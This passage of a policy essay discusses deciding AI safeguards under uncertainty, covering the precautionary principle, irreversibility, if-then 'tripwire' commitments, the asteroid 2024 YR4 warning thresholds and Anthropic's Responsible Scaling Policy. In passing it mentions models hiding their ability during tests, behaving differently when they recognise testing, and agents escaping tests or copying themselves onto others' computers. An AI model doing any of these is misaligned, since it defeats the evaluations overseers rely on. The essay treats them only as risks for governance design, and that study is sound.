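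In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) reaches a similar result for AI using signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal from noise. A regulator can stop a technology, allow it, or wait and monitor. The best choice depends on the expected loss from wrongly stopping the technology divided by the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator should stop the technology if this ratio is low enough, allow it if the ratio is high enough, and wait if it falls in between. If science cannot distinguish dangerous technologies from harmless ones at all, the middle range disappears and the regulator should avoid whichever error has the larger expected loss.

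Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited length and scale. They keep mistakes small while the regulator and the company learn. Sandboxes suit an AI tool for approving loans better than they suit an agent with advanced hacking skills, because the limits work only if the agent can't break out of the trial.

### Irreversibility on both sides

Arrow and Fisher's example supports the common argument that governments should be cautious because some harms are irreversible, since nobody can undo building on the land. In the hospital example, however, option value favours holding back the order, because the government cannot get its money back after a false alarm.

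Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation leaves out and that work in opposite directions. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot recover the cost if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, and that is a reason to act.

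Sunk costs can have a large effect on when a government should act. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, models a government that can permanently cut emissions at any time, at an unrecoverable cost, while the damage done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. With a discount rate of 4% and damage that has no upward or downward trend but typically moves by about 20% a year, the government should wait until the damage is twice as high as an ordinary cost-benefit test would require. Pindyck also reports the economist Charles Kolstad's finding that if a policy has no sunk costs and pollution is permanent, faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start. If some of the policy's cost is sunk, faster learning could be a reason to pollute either more or less.

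Political obstacles to reversing a policy also affect how much evidence it needs. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims includes political inflexibility among the things that make a policy hard to reverse, and says this economic irreversibility is often greater than the irreversibility of the environmental damage. An AI law that no legislature will repeal is hard to reverse even if complying with it is cheap. An expiry date makes the law easier to reverse, so the law needs less evidence.

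In AI governance, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. Nobody can recall published model weights, and a start-up that goes bankrupt during a year-long ban will not reopen when the ban ends. Showing that one option is irreversible is therefore not enough to reject it, because someone also has to check whether the alternative is reversible.

Economists also dispute how far the original result extends. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved it for all-or-nothing choices and for linear benefits. Later work found exceptions when the decision-maker chooses how much to invest. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) replies that the real exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. Many AI policies involve a choice of degree, such as how long to delay a release, so the simple formula can guide them but has not been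 proven for them.

A government can sometimes pay to preserve its ability to act later. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, advises regulators who know little about an irreversible harm to buy an "option" to prevent it later. In the fast version of the hospital example, with a probability of 5%, the government's best choice is to issue the full order at once, at an expected loss of $3.5 billion. Suppose it could instead have the developer hold back the weights for six months, so that a later order would still avert 40% of the damage. It could then wait for the investigation, and its expected loss would be $3.05 billion plus the cost of the hold. The hold would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than $450 million.

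### When delay multiplies the damage

Some harms grow while the government waits. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, study AI as a complex system, one whose many parts affect each other in ways that are hard to predict. They argue that when a risk spreads quickly through such a system, the costs of delay are "often multiplicative", while the costs of acting early are "often linear and additive".

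If an AI agent copies itself onto other people's computers and the number of infected machines doubles every day, ten infected machines today will become 1,280 in a week. Shutting down the service the agent uses costs about the same each day, so starting a week early adds seven days of cost. In the formula, the daily doubling makes f, the share of the damage that later action would avert, fall very quickly. Such growth always slows eventually, but possibly only after most of the damage is done.

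Kolt and colleagues conclude that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. Closing a border, for example, keeps a new disease out only if the disease has not already spread. The formula gives the same result, since an order that averts half the damage is worth issuing at a probability of 2%, but one that averts only a tenth needs a probability of 10%. The authors suggest that regulators sometimes require extra safeguards on the basis of interim results from red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do dangerous things.

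We may not know when it will be too late to act. Pindyck points out that pollution can do barely noticeable damage up to some unknown level and then become catastrophic. If there were a one-in-four chance that waiting six months would make the hospital order useless, and waiting otherwise didn't reduce its effect, acting now would be better at any probability above about 7.5%. A modest chance of missing the deadline therefore matters slightly more than the certain but small loss of effectiveness in the slow case.

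The contrast between multiplying damage and additive costs does not always hold. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats regulation as part of the same complex system, where small rule changes can have disproportionate effects, companies reorganise around new rules in ways that move risk elsewhere, and the most important consequences may appear late and be irreversible. A ban that pushes the best developers into a country with no oversight could be an example. Kolt and colleagues mostly have extra safeguards in mind, whose costs probably add up in a fairly simple way. They qualify their claim with "often" and leave its application to specific cases for later work. Their argument is strongest for harms that spread by themselves through connected systems, and is little help in deciding whether to restrict a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

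### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known legal idea about acting under uncertainty. It has more than twenty definitions, which require very different amounts of evidence.

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted by governments in 1992, contains the most widely known wording of the precautionary principle. Under its Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This is narrower than people often assume, because it covers only serious or irreversible threats and cost-effective measures, and rules out only one reason for delay. A government can still decline to act because the harm is too unlikely or the measure would achieve too little.

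How much evidence an action needs depends heavily on what "cost-effective" means. It could mean the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of protection, which doesn't require estimating the probability of harm. Or it could mean that the benefits exceed the costs, which again requires something like p > C ÷ (eL). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* stresses the difference between cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis, while Kaivanto prefers to read the phrase as a cost-benefit test.

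Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a list of four versions from the law professor Richard Stewart. The AI examples are invented.

| Version | What it requires | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Scientific uncertainty alone does not rule out regulation | A regulator may demand incident reports before anyone has proved that agents are dangerous |
| Margin of safety | Limits are stricter than the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | A developer must add safeguards when a model reaches half the hacking score that experts fear |
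| Best available technology | Activities that might do substantial harm must use the best protection available, unless their supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | Every advanced model must run under the best monitoring that exists |
| Prohibitory | Activities that might do substantial harm are banned, unless their supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | Nobody may train a larger model without first showing that it poses no appreciable risk |

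The last two put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. So does the Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued after a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and doesn't mention the cost of the measures or how serious the harm must be. An August 2026 opinion piece in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Humanity must adopt AI safeguards before it's too late*, quotes this wording and applies it to AI.

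Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, gave an even stronger version in 2002, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that risky activities should not go ahead "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto points out that, taken literally, this requires certainty, a higher standard than criminal courts use. Researchers cannot be certain about advanced AI, so in practice the rule would ban it indefinitely.

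### Whether the principle forbids everything

Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance. Regulation, inaction and every step in between create some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids all of them. For example, if a government allows a medical AI model, some patients may die from its bad advice, but if the government keeps it off the market for that reason, others may die of illnesses the model would have caught.

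Cass Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to work only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. Countries also choose which dangers to be careful about. Europe has been stricter about hormones in beef, and the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood.

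Sunstein accepts the weak versions. He calls them a truism, though a useful one, since in a 1998 survey nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real. He writes that the main task for the weak version is to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This is very close to allowing research on a guess but requiring more evidence for costly action.

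In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle. He says each version of it has three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how much we must know about it, and what precaution follows. Proportionality connects these parts and requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version must not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

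*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version of the principle which says that if there is a scientifically plausible way for an activity to lead to a catastrophe, that activity should be "phased out or significantly restricted". Someone could use this to ban advanced AI, because a model might help a terrorist start a pandemic. But it is also plausible that a ban would prevent researchers from finding a vaccine in time for a natural pandemic, so the same rule would forbid the ban, which violates Steel's consistency requirement.

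A regulator can fix a precautionary rule that contradicts itself by requiring stronger evidence before the rule applies or a milder precaution once it does. For instance, the rule might apply only when tests show that a model helps novices make a pathogen, and require only that the developer block requests for such help. Nobody has plausibly explained how blocking those requests could cause a pandemic, so the rule no longer contradicts itself.

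Steel's reply refutes the claim that every strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent. But to apply his consistency check, a regulator has to study the dangers of the precaution as seriously as those of the technology, which is largely what Sunstein wanted. Unlike the formula, the check needs no probabilities, so a regulator can use it when nobody trusts the estimates.

The European Commission uses proportionality in a more familiar sense. In its guidance from 2000, it says that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and should take account of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Sunstein finds most of this sensible but objects to the instruction to put health before economic considerations, since a tiny improvement in health would not justify enormous spending.

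Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, took a different approach in 2006. Under his Core Precautionary Principle, decision-makers should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, but only when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face a realistic threat of an unacceptable outcome from the other options. In the hospital example, the worst outcomes are losses of $51 billion for acting now, $61 billion for waiting and $100 billion for never acting. Maximin favors acting now even if the chance of harm is one in a billion, so it would be a bad rule without the conditions.

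Mirror-image bacteria seem to fit Gardiner's conditions well, because nobody can put a reliable probability on a disaster and the world would lose little by never making them. Advanced AI fits less well, because the probabilities are just as unreliable but many people care a great deal about the medicines and scientific discoveries they might lose without it. Gardiner's principle therefore gives much clearer support for restricting an AI capability with few legitimate uses, such as designing more infectious pathogens, than for stopping AI development.

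*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues, against Gardiner, that a few navigation practices match people's intuitions about caution better than his rule does, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong. If so, a government should spend less time deciding how precautionary to be in general and more time comparing specific measures, such as testing before release and logging what agents do.

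### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula needs a value for p, but people's estimates of p for the worst AI harms differ by a factor of ten or more. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) distinguishes cases where regulators know the probability from cases where they know only a range, such as between 1% and 10%.

A government can sometimes decide with only a rough range for the probability. Suppose two advisers put it at 1% and 10%. If the hospital harm is fast and the government can recover most of the cost of its order, the required probability is 0.5%, so both advisers should support the order. If the harm is slow and the order costs $2 billion that nobody can recover, the required probability is about 17%, so both should prefer to wait. Their disagreement matters only when the required probability is between 1% and 10%. Governments can often redesign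 a measure so that its required probability falls outside that range, for example by adding an expiry date or exempting hospitals and universities.

Putting a limit on L is harder. If someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, the required probability falls to zero, which is the problem of Pascal's wager again. Kaivanto uses the term "protected values" for things people refuse to trade against anything else, and notes that some supporters of innovation treat progress this way. When both sides refuse to make trade-offs, no calculation can settle their disagreement.

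A precaution can also raise the chance of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Suppose a national ban lowers the probability of an AI disaster by one percentage point because domestic developers stop, but raises it by two points because a less careful foreign developer takes the lead. The ban then raises the probability by a net one point, which makes things worse however bad the disaster would be, even infinitely bad. Both effects are hard to estimate, but debate about the ban should focus on them.

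People may also reasonably give the worst outcomes more weight than the formula does. A 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths has an expected toll of one death, yet most people would spend much more to prevent it than to prevent one ordinary death. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving extra weight to bad scenarios even when the probabilities are known precisely. If the government counted the hospital damage double for this reason, the probability it needed in the slow case would fall from 9% to about 4.8%. The extra weight makes a government more cautious, but its decision still depends on the other outcomes too.

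The formula also adds together everyone's gains and losses, although they fall on different people. The developer loses the sales, while the hospitals and their patients suffer the attacks. If the developer expects to bear the whole cost of the order but only a tenth of the damage, then in the slow case it will prefer to wait unless the probability is above 50%, compared with 9% for society as a whole. An official who expects blame for any attack but bears only a tenth of the cost of a needless order will want to act at 1%. The developer and the official can disagree this much even if both are honest and read the evidence correctly.

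Setting the standard in advance does not remove this problem. A year before release, the developer may not know which model will fail a test, but it already knows that it will pay for the safeguards and that other people will suffer most of the harm. If the developer sets the standard alone, it will probably require too much evidence, so the people who would be harmed need some say in the standard.

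## The parts of a trigger point

A good trigger point specifies in advance what counts as dangerous, who checks and what happens next. People outside an AI company can have a say in its standards only if the company writes those standards down in enough detail to argue about. A promise to add safeguards "if the model becomes dangerous" is little use to them, because the company can still decide all three things later.

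In the hospital example, the government considered an order limiting a model to vetted customers because criminals might use it to attack hospital networks. A trigger point for that order might have these seven parts. The figures are invented.

| Part | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The longest hacking task the model can reliably complete, in hours of a skilled person's work | People argue about which evidence counts |
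| Threshold | 9 hours | Someone who wants to release the model can call any result acceptable |
| Safety buffer | 11 hours, because experts think a real attack on a hospital takes about 20 | The safeguards arrive after the danger |
| Who measures, and how often | An outside laboratory, before release and every three months afterwards | The developer marks its own work, or the model improves between tests and nobody notices |
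| Action and deadline | Within two months, the developer sells only to vetted customers | A bad result starts a discussion and nothing else |
| Default if the result is inconclusive | The developer acts as if the model had reached the threshold until a new test settles the matter | Anyone who gains from delay has a reason to keep the results unclear |
| Rule for standing down | The restriction ends once the model fails twice in a row to break into a copy of the hospitals' updated network | A needless restriction stays in force, and developers resist the next one |

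The size of the safety buffer depends on how much can change before the safeguards are ready. If tests are three months apart and vetting takes two months to set up, a model could cross the threshold the day after a test and stay on general sale for another five months. If the developer kept updating its model and the length of these tasks doubled every 4.7 months, as in the AI Security Institute's February estimate, a 9-hour model would become a 19-hour model in five months (9 × 2^(5/4.7)), just short of the danger level. With monthly tests and one month to set up vetting, the threshold could rise to 14 hours. A developer that tests often and prepares its safeguards early can therefore set the trigger closer to the danger level and will have fewer false alarms.

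The default response to inconclusive results matters more in AI than in most fields because the science is immature and produces many of them. OpenAI sets a clear default for top-priority alerts by expecting staff to pause the activity if they are still unsure after 30 minutes.

Like an expiry date, a rule for standing down makes a false alarm cheaper, so people can agree to the trigger on less evidence.

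### A model that could advise a novice

AI companies began adopting trigger points of this kind in late 2023. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR that year to develop the idea and publicly argue for it, and he explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his version of the if-then commitment, the developer also promises to delay release or further development if the safeguards are not ready. He calls the capability that requires those safeguards the "tripwire".

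Karnofsky's main example is a model that could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. A model that advised as well as an expert would offer the same help to every user. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model reaches the tripwire if it would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer then has to make sure that even determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the model's weights. If the developer cannot do both, it should not release the model or even store it.

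Testing for the tripwire is difficult, because the most informative experiment is one that nobody should run. Karnofsky describes a series of substitutes, each cheaper and less like the real thing:

- **The ideal experiment:** novices with basic equipment and the model try to produce and release a weapon, and researchers compare them with novices who have no model. This would create the disaster it is meant to study.
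- **A harmless stand-in:** novices attempt laboratory tasks that are about as hard as the difficult parts of the real work but use safe materials. Such trials are slow and expensive.
- **An expert in place of the model:** a human expert advises novices by text message. Researchers learn which steps need the most help, and whether expert advice makes as much difference as they feared. They can then turn the conversations into quick questions for a model.
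- **A question test:** testers ask the model about biology and chemistry and compare its answers with those of people who have no advanced model to help them. This was the most common kind of test in 2024.

A test that is easier than the real task can show that a model is safe, but not that it is dangerous. Similarly, someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length cannot swim the Channel either. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that all the dangerous models and 80% of the safe ones do well on a question test. A model that does badly is then certainly safe, but a good score raises the probability of danger only from 5% to about 6%. As models improve, the test stops being useful even for reassurance, because once 99% of safe models do well, hardly any get the bad score that would clear them.

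A bad score is reassuring only if the easy task is a necessary step towards the hard one and the testers have got the model's best performance. A model might do badly because the testers prompted it poorly, gave it too few tools, or failed to notice that it was hiding its ability. Karnofsky therefore wants skilled researchers to have enough time and resources to get that best performance. A good score can also mislead if the model has only memorised similar questions.

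Question tests were good enough in 2024, when Karnofsky thought that even the best models were not close to the tripwire. By 2025, several developers were adding safeguards because their tests could not rule the danger out. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, December 2024) had proposed that developers prepare for this by describing a "limit eval" for each tripwire, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and add the costly safeguards.

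This rule is sensible because it gives a developer a next step when there is no harder test left to try. But a trial with human volunteers can take months, so the developer has to start preparing it while the quicker tests still work.

Karnofsky wants tripwires only for threats that are plausible, could arise soon, could do enormous damage, and require safeguards that are hard to put in place. For damage, he looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He thinks developers can adopt quick, cheap safeguards as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible, without waiting for a trigger.

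Karnofsky's own list of six tripwires shows how hard it is to choose them in advance. Two concerned hacking, and he thought the case for those was probably weaker than for some of the others. Less than two years later, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking skill. He had warned that such lists might soon look ill-conceived, which is a good reason to give each list a review date.

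### Why people who disagree about timing can agree on a trigger

Someone who expects dangerous models next year can sign the same if-then commitment as someone who thinks they will never arrive. The pessimist expects it to require safeguards soon, while the sceptic expects it to require little more than testing.

Suppose the tests cost $5 million a year and the safeguards would cost $500 million. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance that the trigger will fire within two years expects to spend $20 million, half of it on tests. A pessimist who puts the chance at 80% expects to spend $410 million, but also thinks the world will probably need the safeguards. They can start testing without first agreeing on the timing.

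The two sides still have to agree on what should set off the trigger. If the sceptic thinks the test will flag harmless models, the commitment looks burdensome after all, and the original disagreement becomes a disagreement about the threshold. Karnofsky also accepts that people who think the risks are huge and imminent may never find such commitments cautious enough, because no test can fully rule out a dangerous capability.

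A company's promise does not bind its competitors. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival that ignores such rules is close to building a more capable model. The clause would protect careful companies from falling behind, but it would also release them from their promises when two developers are racing towards a dangerous capability. He concludes that voluntary commitments will not be enough in the long run and that governments will have to regulate.

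### Compute, capability, risk and incidents

A trigger can be based on computing power, capability, risk or an incident. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on the first three. An incident trigger starts an action once a stated event has happened. The examples are invented.

| Type | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
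| Compute threshold | A developer must register any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Easy to measure, and to predict before training starts | Only loosely related to danger |
| Capability threshold | A developer must add safeguards if its model can guide a novice to a weapon | Testers can check it before any harm occurs | Leaves out how many attackers there are and how good society's defences are |
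| Risk threshold | A developer may not release a model that adds more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack | Concerns the harm itself | Nobody can estimate the risk reliably |
| Incident trigger | A developer must stop training if an agent gets onto the internet without permission | Needs no forecast and is hard to argue away | May come too late, or never if nobody notices the event |

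Risk thresholds are common in older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per hour of flight. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The big advantage of such limits is that they apply the same standard to very different dangers. A company that instead sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may unknowingly accept far more risk from one than from the other.

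Koessler and colleagues want companies to use a risk threshold mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use a certain model to shut down a hospital network. If 20 gangs try each year and the developer's safeguards stop 95% of them, one gang gets through on average. The capability threshold should then be the level at which the model gives that gang about a 1% chance of success. But if 200 gangs try, ten get through on average, and the acceptable chance for each falls to about 0.1%.

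The calculation makes the developer's assumptions visible, but it also shows how much the threshold depends on a number nobody knows. This is why Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should, for now, inform decisions but not determine them. They also warn that a strict risk threshold would tempt companies to produce low estimates. A company that sets an acceptable level in advance cannot move the limit afterwards, but it can still adjust the estimate.

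There is also no agreed level to copy from elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose a level for AI.

Koessler and colleagues recommend compute thresholds only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve closer examination. Capability thresholds can then determine which of those models need more safeguards. This arrangement seems right for now, with incident triggers as a backstop for dangers that nobody thought to test for.

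### Triggers that wait for harm

An incident trigger can respond to a near miss or to actual damage. The difference matters little when the damage comes from many small incidents. Karnofsky's example is a model that is very good at fraud. After the first cases, banks would probably invest more in detecting fraud and might greatly reduce the danger before losses became too large. He thinks such risks may be better handled by watching and reacting than by promises made in advance.

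Waiting is much worse when most of the damage comes at once or becomes hard to stop. Before famine struck southern Somalia in 2011, forecasters gave 11 months of early warning, including a specific famine warning three months ahead. Donors had the evidence early enough, but in practice their trigger was the famine itself. According to *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015), the international appeal for Somalia was only 47% funded during several months of urgent warnings. Within two months after famine was declared, donors had given more than the amount originally requested, but by then the situation was so much worse that the amount requested had nearly doubled.

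Coughlan de Perez and colleagues proposed a remedy that aid organisations such as the Red Cross now use. The organisation decides in advance which forecast will trigger which action, sets the money aside, and names the people who must act. It can take cheap steps on a weak forecast but needs a strong one for something as disruptive as an evacuation.

This system allows for some unnecessary responses. In one British trial, flooding followed only 9 of 36 advisory warnings, so an organisation that acted on all of them would have acted in vain three times out of four. If each response cost $10,000, it would spend $40,000 for every real flood, which would still be worthwhile if acting early saved more than that. A flood drill would easily be worthwhile by this measure, but evacuating a city may not be, as the Netherlands found in 1995, when about 200,000 people left their homes and the dykes held.

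Thompson and Gibbins (2026) say in *Managing basis risks effectively* that false alarms are an inherent part of a working system. If an agency acts whenever a reliable forecast gives exactly a 75% chance of disaster, one response in four will be unnecessary. Waiting for a more certain forecast would leave the agency less time to act. Thompson and Gibbins surveyed 28 people who work in the field and interviewed six, and many gave examples of triggers that had fired wrongly or failed to fire. Both kinds of error were hard to explain to the public and reduced trust.

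The German Red Cross points out that a standard procedure also protects managers from blame if they follow it and no disaster comes. The same protection would help an AI company's safety staff, who might otherwise hesitate to delay a profitable model on evidence that could turn out to be wrong.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have one of the most mature systems of trigger points, and they had to use it in early 2025. On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. It had a small chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, records how the estimates changed.

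| Date | Estimated chance of impact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2024 | About 0.05% | Automatic systems alert the teams that calculate orbits |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% | Observatories keep tracking the asteroid |
| January 27 | Just over 1% | Three centres agree that it has crossed the warning threshold |
| January 29 | 1.3% | Astronomers formally notify the United Nations and the space agencies' planning group |
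| February 5 | 1.6% | The planning group decides it is too early to recommend a mission |
| February 18 | 3.1% | The estimate peaks, and new observations begin to bring it down |
| February 20 | Below 1% | Observations continue, to confirm the fall |
| February 23 | 0.004% | Astronomers issue the all-clear the next day |

NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1%, while the European Space Agency (ESA) put the peak at 2.8%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that the rise and fall followed an expected pattern. At first, astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a wide region that includes the Earth. If the Earth takes up one-hundredth of that region, the chance of impact is 1%. If better observations halve the region and the Earth is still inside it, the chance doubles to 2%. A few more observations usually shrink the region until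 the Earth is outside it, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

The thresholds were years old by then. In SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018), the space agencies' planning group set out three:

- The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a warning if an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth.
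- Space agencies start planning possible missions if the chance is above 1%, the object is larger than 50 metres and the impact would come within 50 years.
- Governments start preparing on the ground if the chance is above 10%, the object is larger than 20 metres and the impact would come within 20 years.

Planning a mission therefore requires a larger asteroid than issuing a warning does, but the same probability of impact. The document describes 1% as a compromise between alarming people too much and warning them too late. About 99 of every 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss, so the people who chose the figure knew that nearly all their warnings would be about asteroids that miss.

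Astronomers took the cheap steps early. They sent notices, shared data and booked time on larger telescopes, including the James Webb Space Telescope. They considered using NASA's Lucy spacecraft to observe the asteroid, but decided against it because of the cost and risk, and because telescopes on the ground could improve the orbit estimate just as much. Nobody launched a mission to deflect the asteroid or prepared to evacuate anyone.

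Formal mission planning never started, even though the asteroid, then estimated at 40 to 90 metres in size, had arguably met the threshold for it. The planning group met on January 31 and judged it too early to act. It agreed to decide on further steps by late April or early May, when the asteroid would fade from view, or sooner if the threat grew. Borzych explains that the thresholds were only guidance and that waiting for the spring observations would lose little time.

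That was a good decision, but it depended on having nearly eight years to prepare and on a group with no product to sell. An AI company with the same freedom to ignore its own threshold would have a strong financial reason to do so. Even the astronomers had less time than it might seem, because NASA engineers later concluded that a spacecraft to examine the asteroid could not be launched as early as December 2025 with current technology.

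The astronomers also decided in advance what would prompt their next notice. On February 4, while the probability of an impact was still rising, IAWN (2025) agreed to issue another notice if it rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. The third condition covered an inconclusive result, since nobody would be able to see the asteroid again until 2028. The second condition was met, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on February 24. Because the rule was public and came from the people who had raised the alarm, the all-clear did not look like an embarrassed attempt to back down.

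The system still missed some chances to observe the asteroid. A radar measurement in the first few days could have greatly improved the estimate of its orbit, but the asteroid left the view of the only suitable radar at about the time astronomers confirmed that it deserved attention. An infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed the asteroid until January 2, but the telescope's users had not heard about it. NASA has since tested automatic alerts at a much lower level of risk. Very weak evidence is enough to justify an alert if the only response needed is to point a telescope.

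### Why AI has no equivalent of an orbit

The asteroid system works because astronomers understand the physics. They can turn a set of observations into a probability, and each good observation makes it more precise. Three centres calculated the probability separately, and their initial results were within 20% of each other. None of the centres stood to gain from a low estimate, and observing the asteroid didn't affect its course. Astronomers could also predict how the estimate might change. In its first notice, IAWN said that the chance of impact might rise to a couple of tens of percent but would more likely fall back below 1%.

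No calculation converts an AI model's test scores into the probability of a disaster. Experts' estimates of that probability differ by a factor of ten or more, the developer holds much of the data, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. More testing may not narrow the gap between estimates, because the experts disagree about what the scores mean.

Thompson and Gibbins distinguish two ways a forecast can fail. An unlikely outcome may happen even though the forecast was sound, or the probabilities themselves may be wrong. Astronomers mostly face the first problem. A weather service can guard against the second by checking whether rain falls on about 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance, but estimates of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way.

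A rule that started safeguards at a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe would therefore lead to prolonged argument about whether the chance was really 1%. For now, AI trigger points have to use observable events, such as a model completing a hacking task or an agent escaping from a test. The thresholds will be partly arbitrary, so they need wide safety buffers and frequent revision. Developers and governments can still copy the astronomers' practice of taking low-effort steps on weak evidence and deciding beforehand what would make them do more or stop.

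## How AI companies' trigger points have worked, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic began using such trigger points in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The leading models were then little more than chat interfaces, so the policy dealt mostly with dangers that did not exist yet. It grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for everything Anthropic sold. ASL-3 added stricter measures against misuse and theft, which Anthropic had to apply once a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. If Anthropic could not prepare adequate protections in time, it would pause development and release, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

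Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it did not know what protecting much more capable models would involve. That was reasonable in 2023, but it meant the company had promised to pause unless it met standards that nobody had written yet.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said it had hoped that its staff would build safeguards faster if a launch depended on them, and that competitors would copy the policy. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. It had also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the safeguards became too difficult for one company.

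Some of this happened. Anthropic built better safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. California, New York and the European Union have since started requiring developers to publish such policies. But crossing a threshold was much less persuasive than Anthropic had expected.

The company also did not always follow its own rules. Anthropic's (2026) online history of the policy lists several lapses from the first year, all of which the company thought posed minimal risk. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer, measured in how much further a developer could scale up a model before it became dangerous, but Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. Its methods could not predict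 the buffer with any confidence, so the company used rough estimates and could not be sure that its trigger was a safe distance from the danger.

### Acting without proof in May 2025

The first big decision came in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that in internal tests the model advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. The results were worrying, but they did not show that a novice would succeed.

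The policy required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic adds in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had anticipated the decision with its previous model and wanted to test and refine the protections before it needed them.

Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also offered rewards to anyone who found a way around them. To make the model's weights harder to steal, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them under these limits would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

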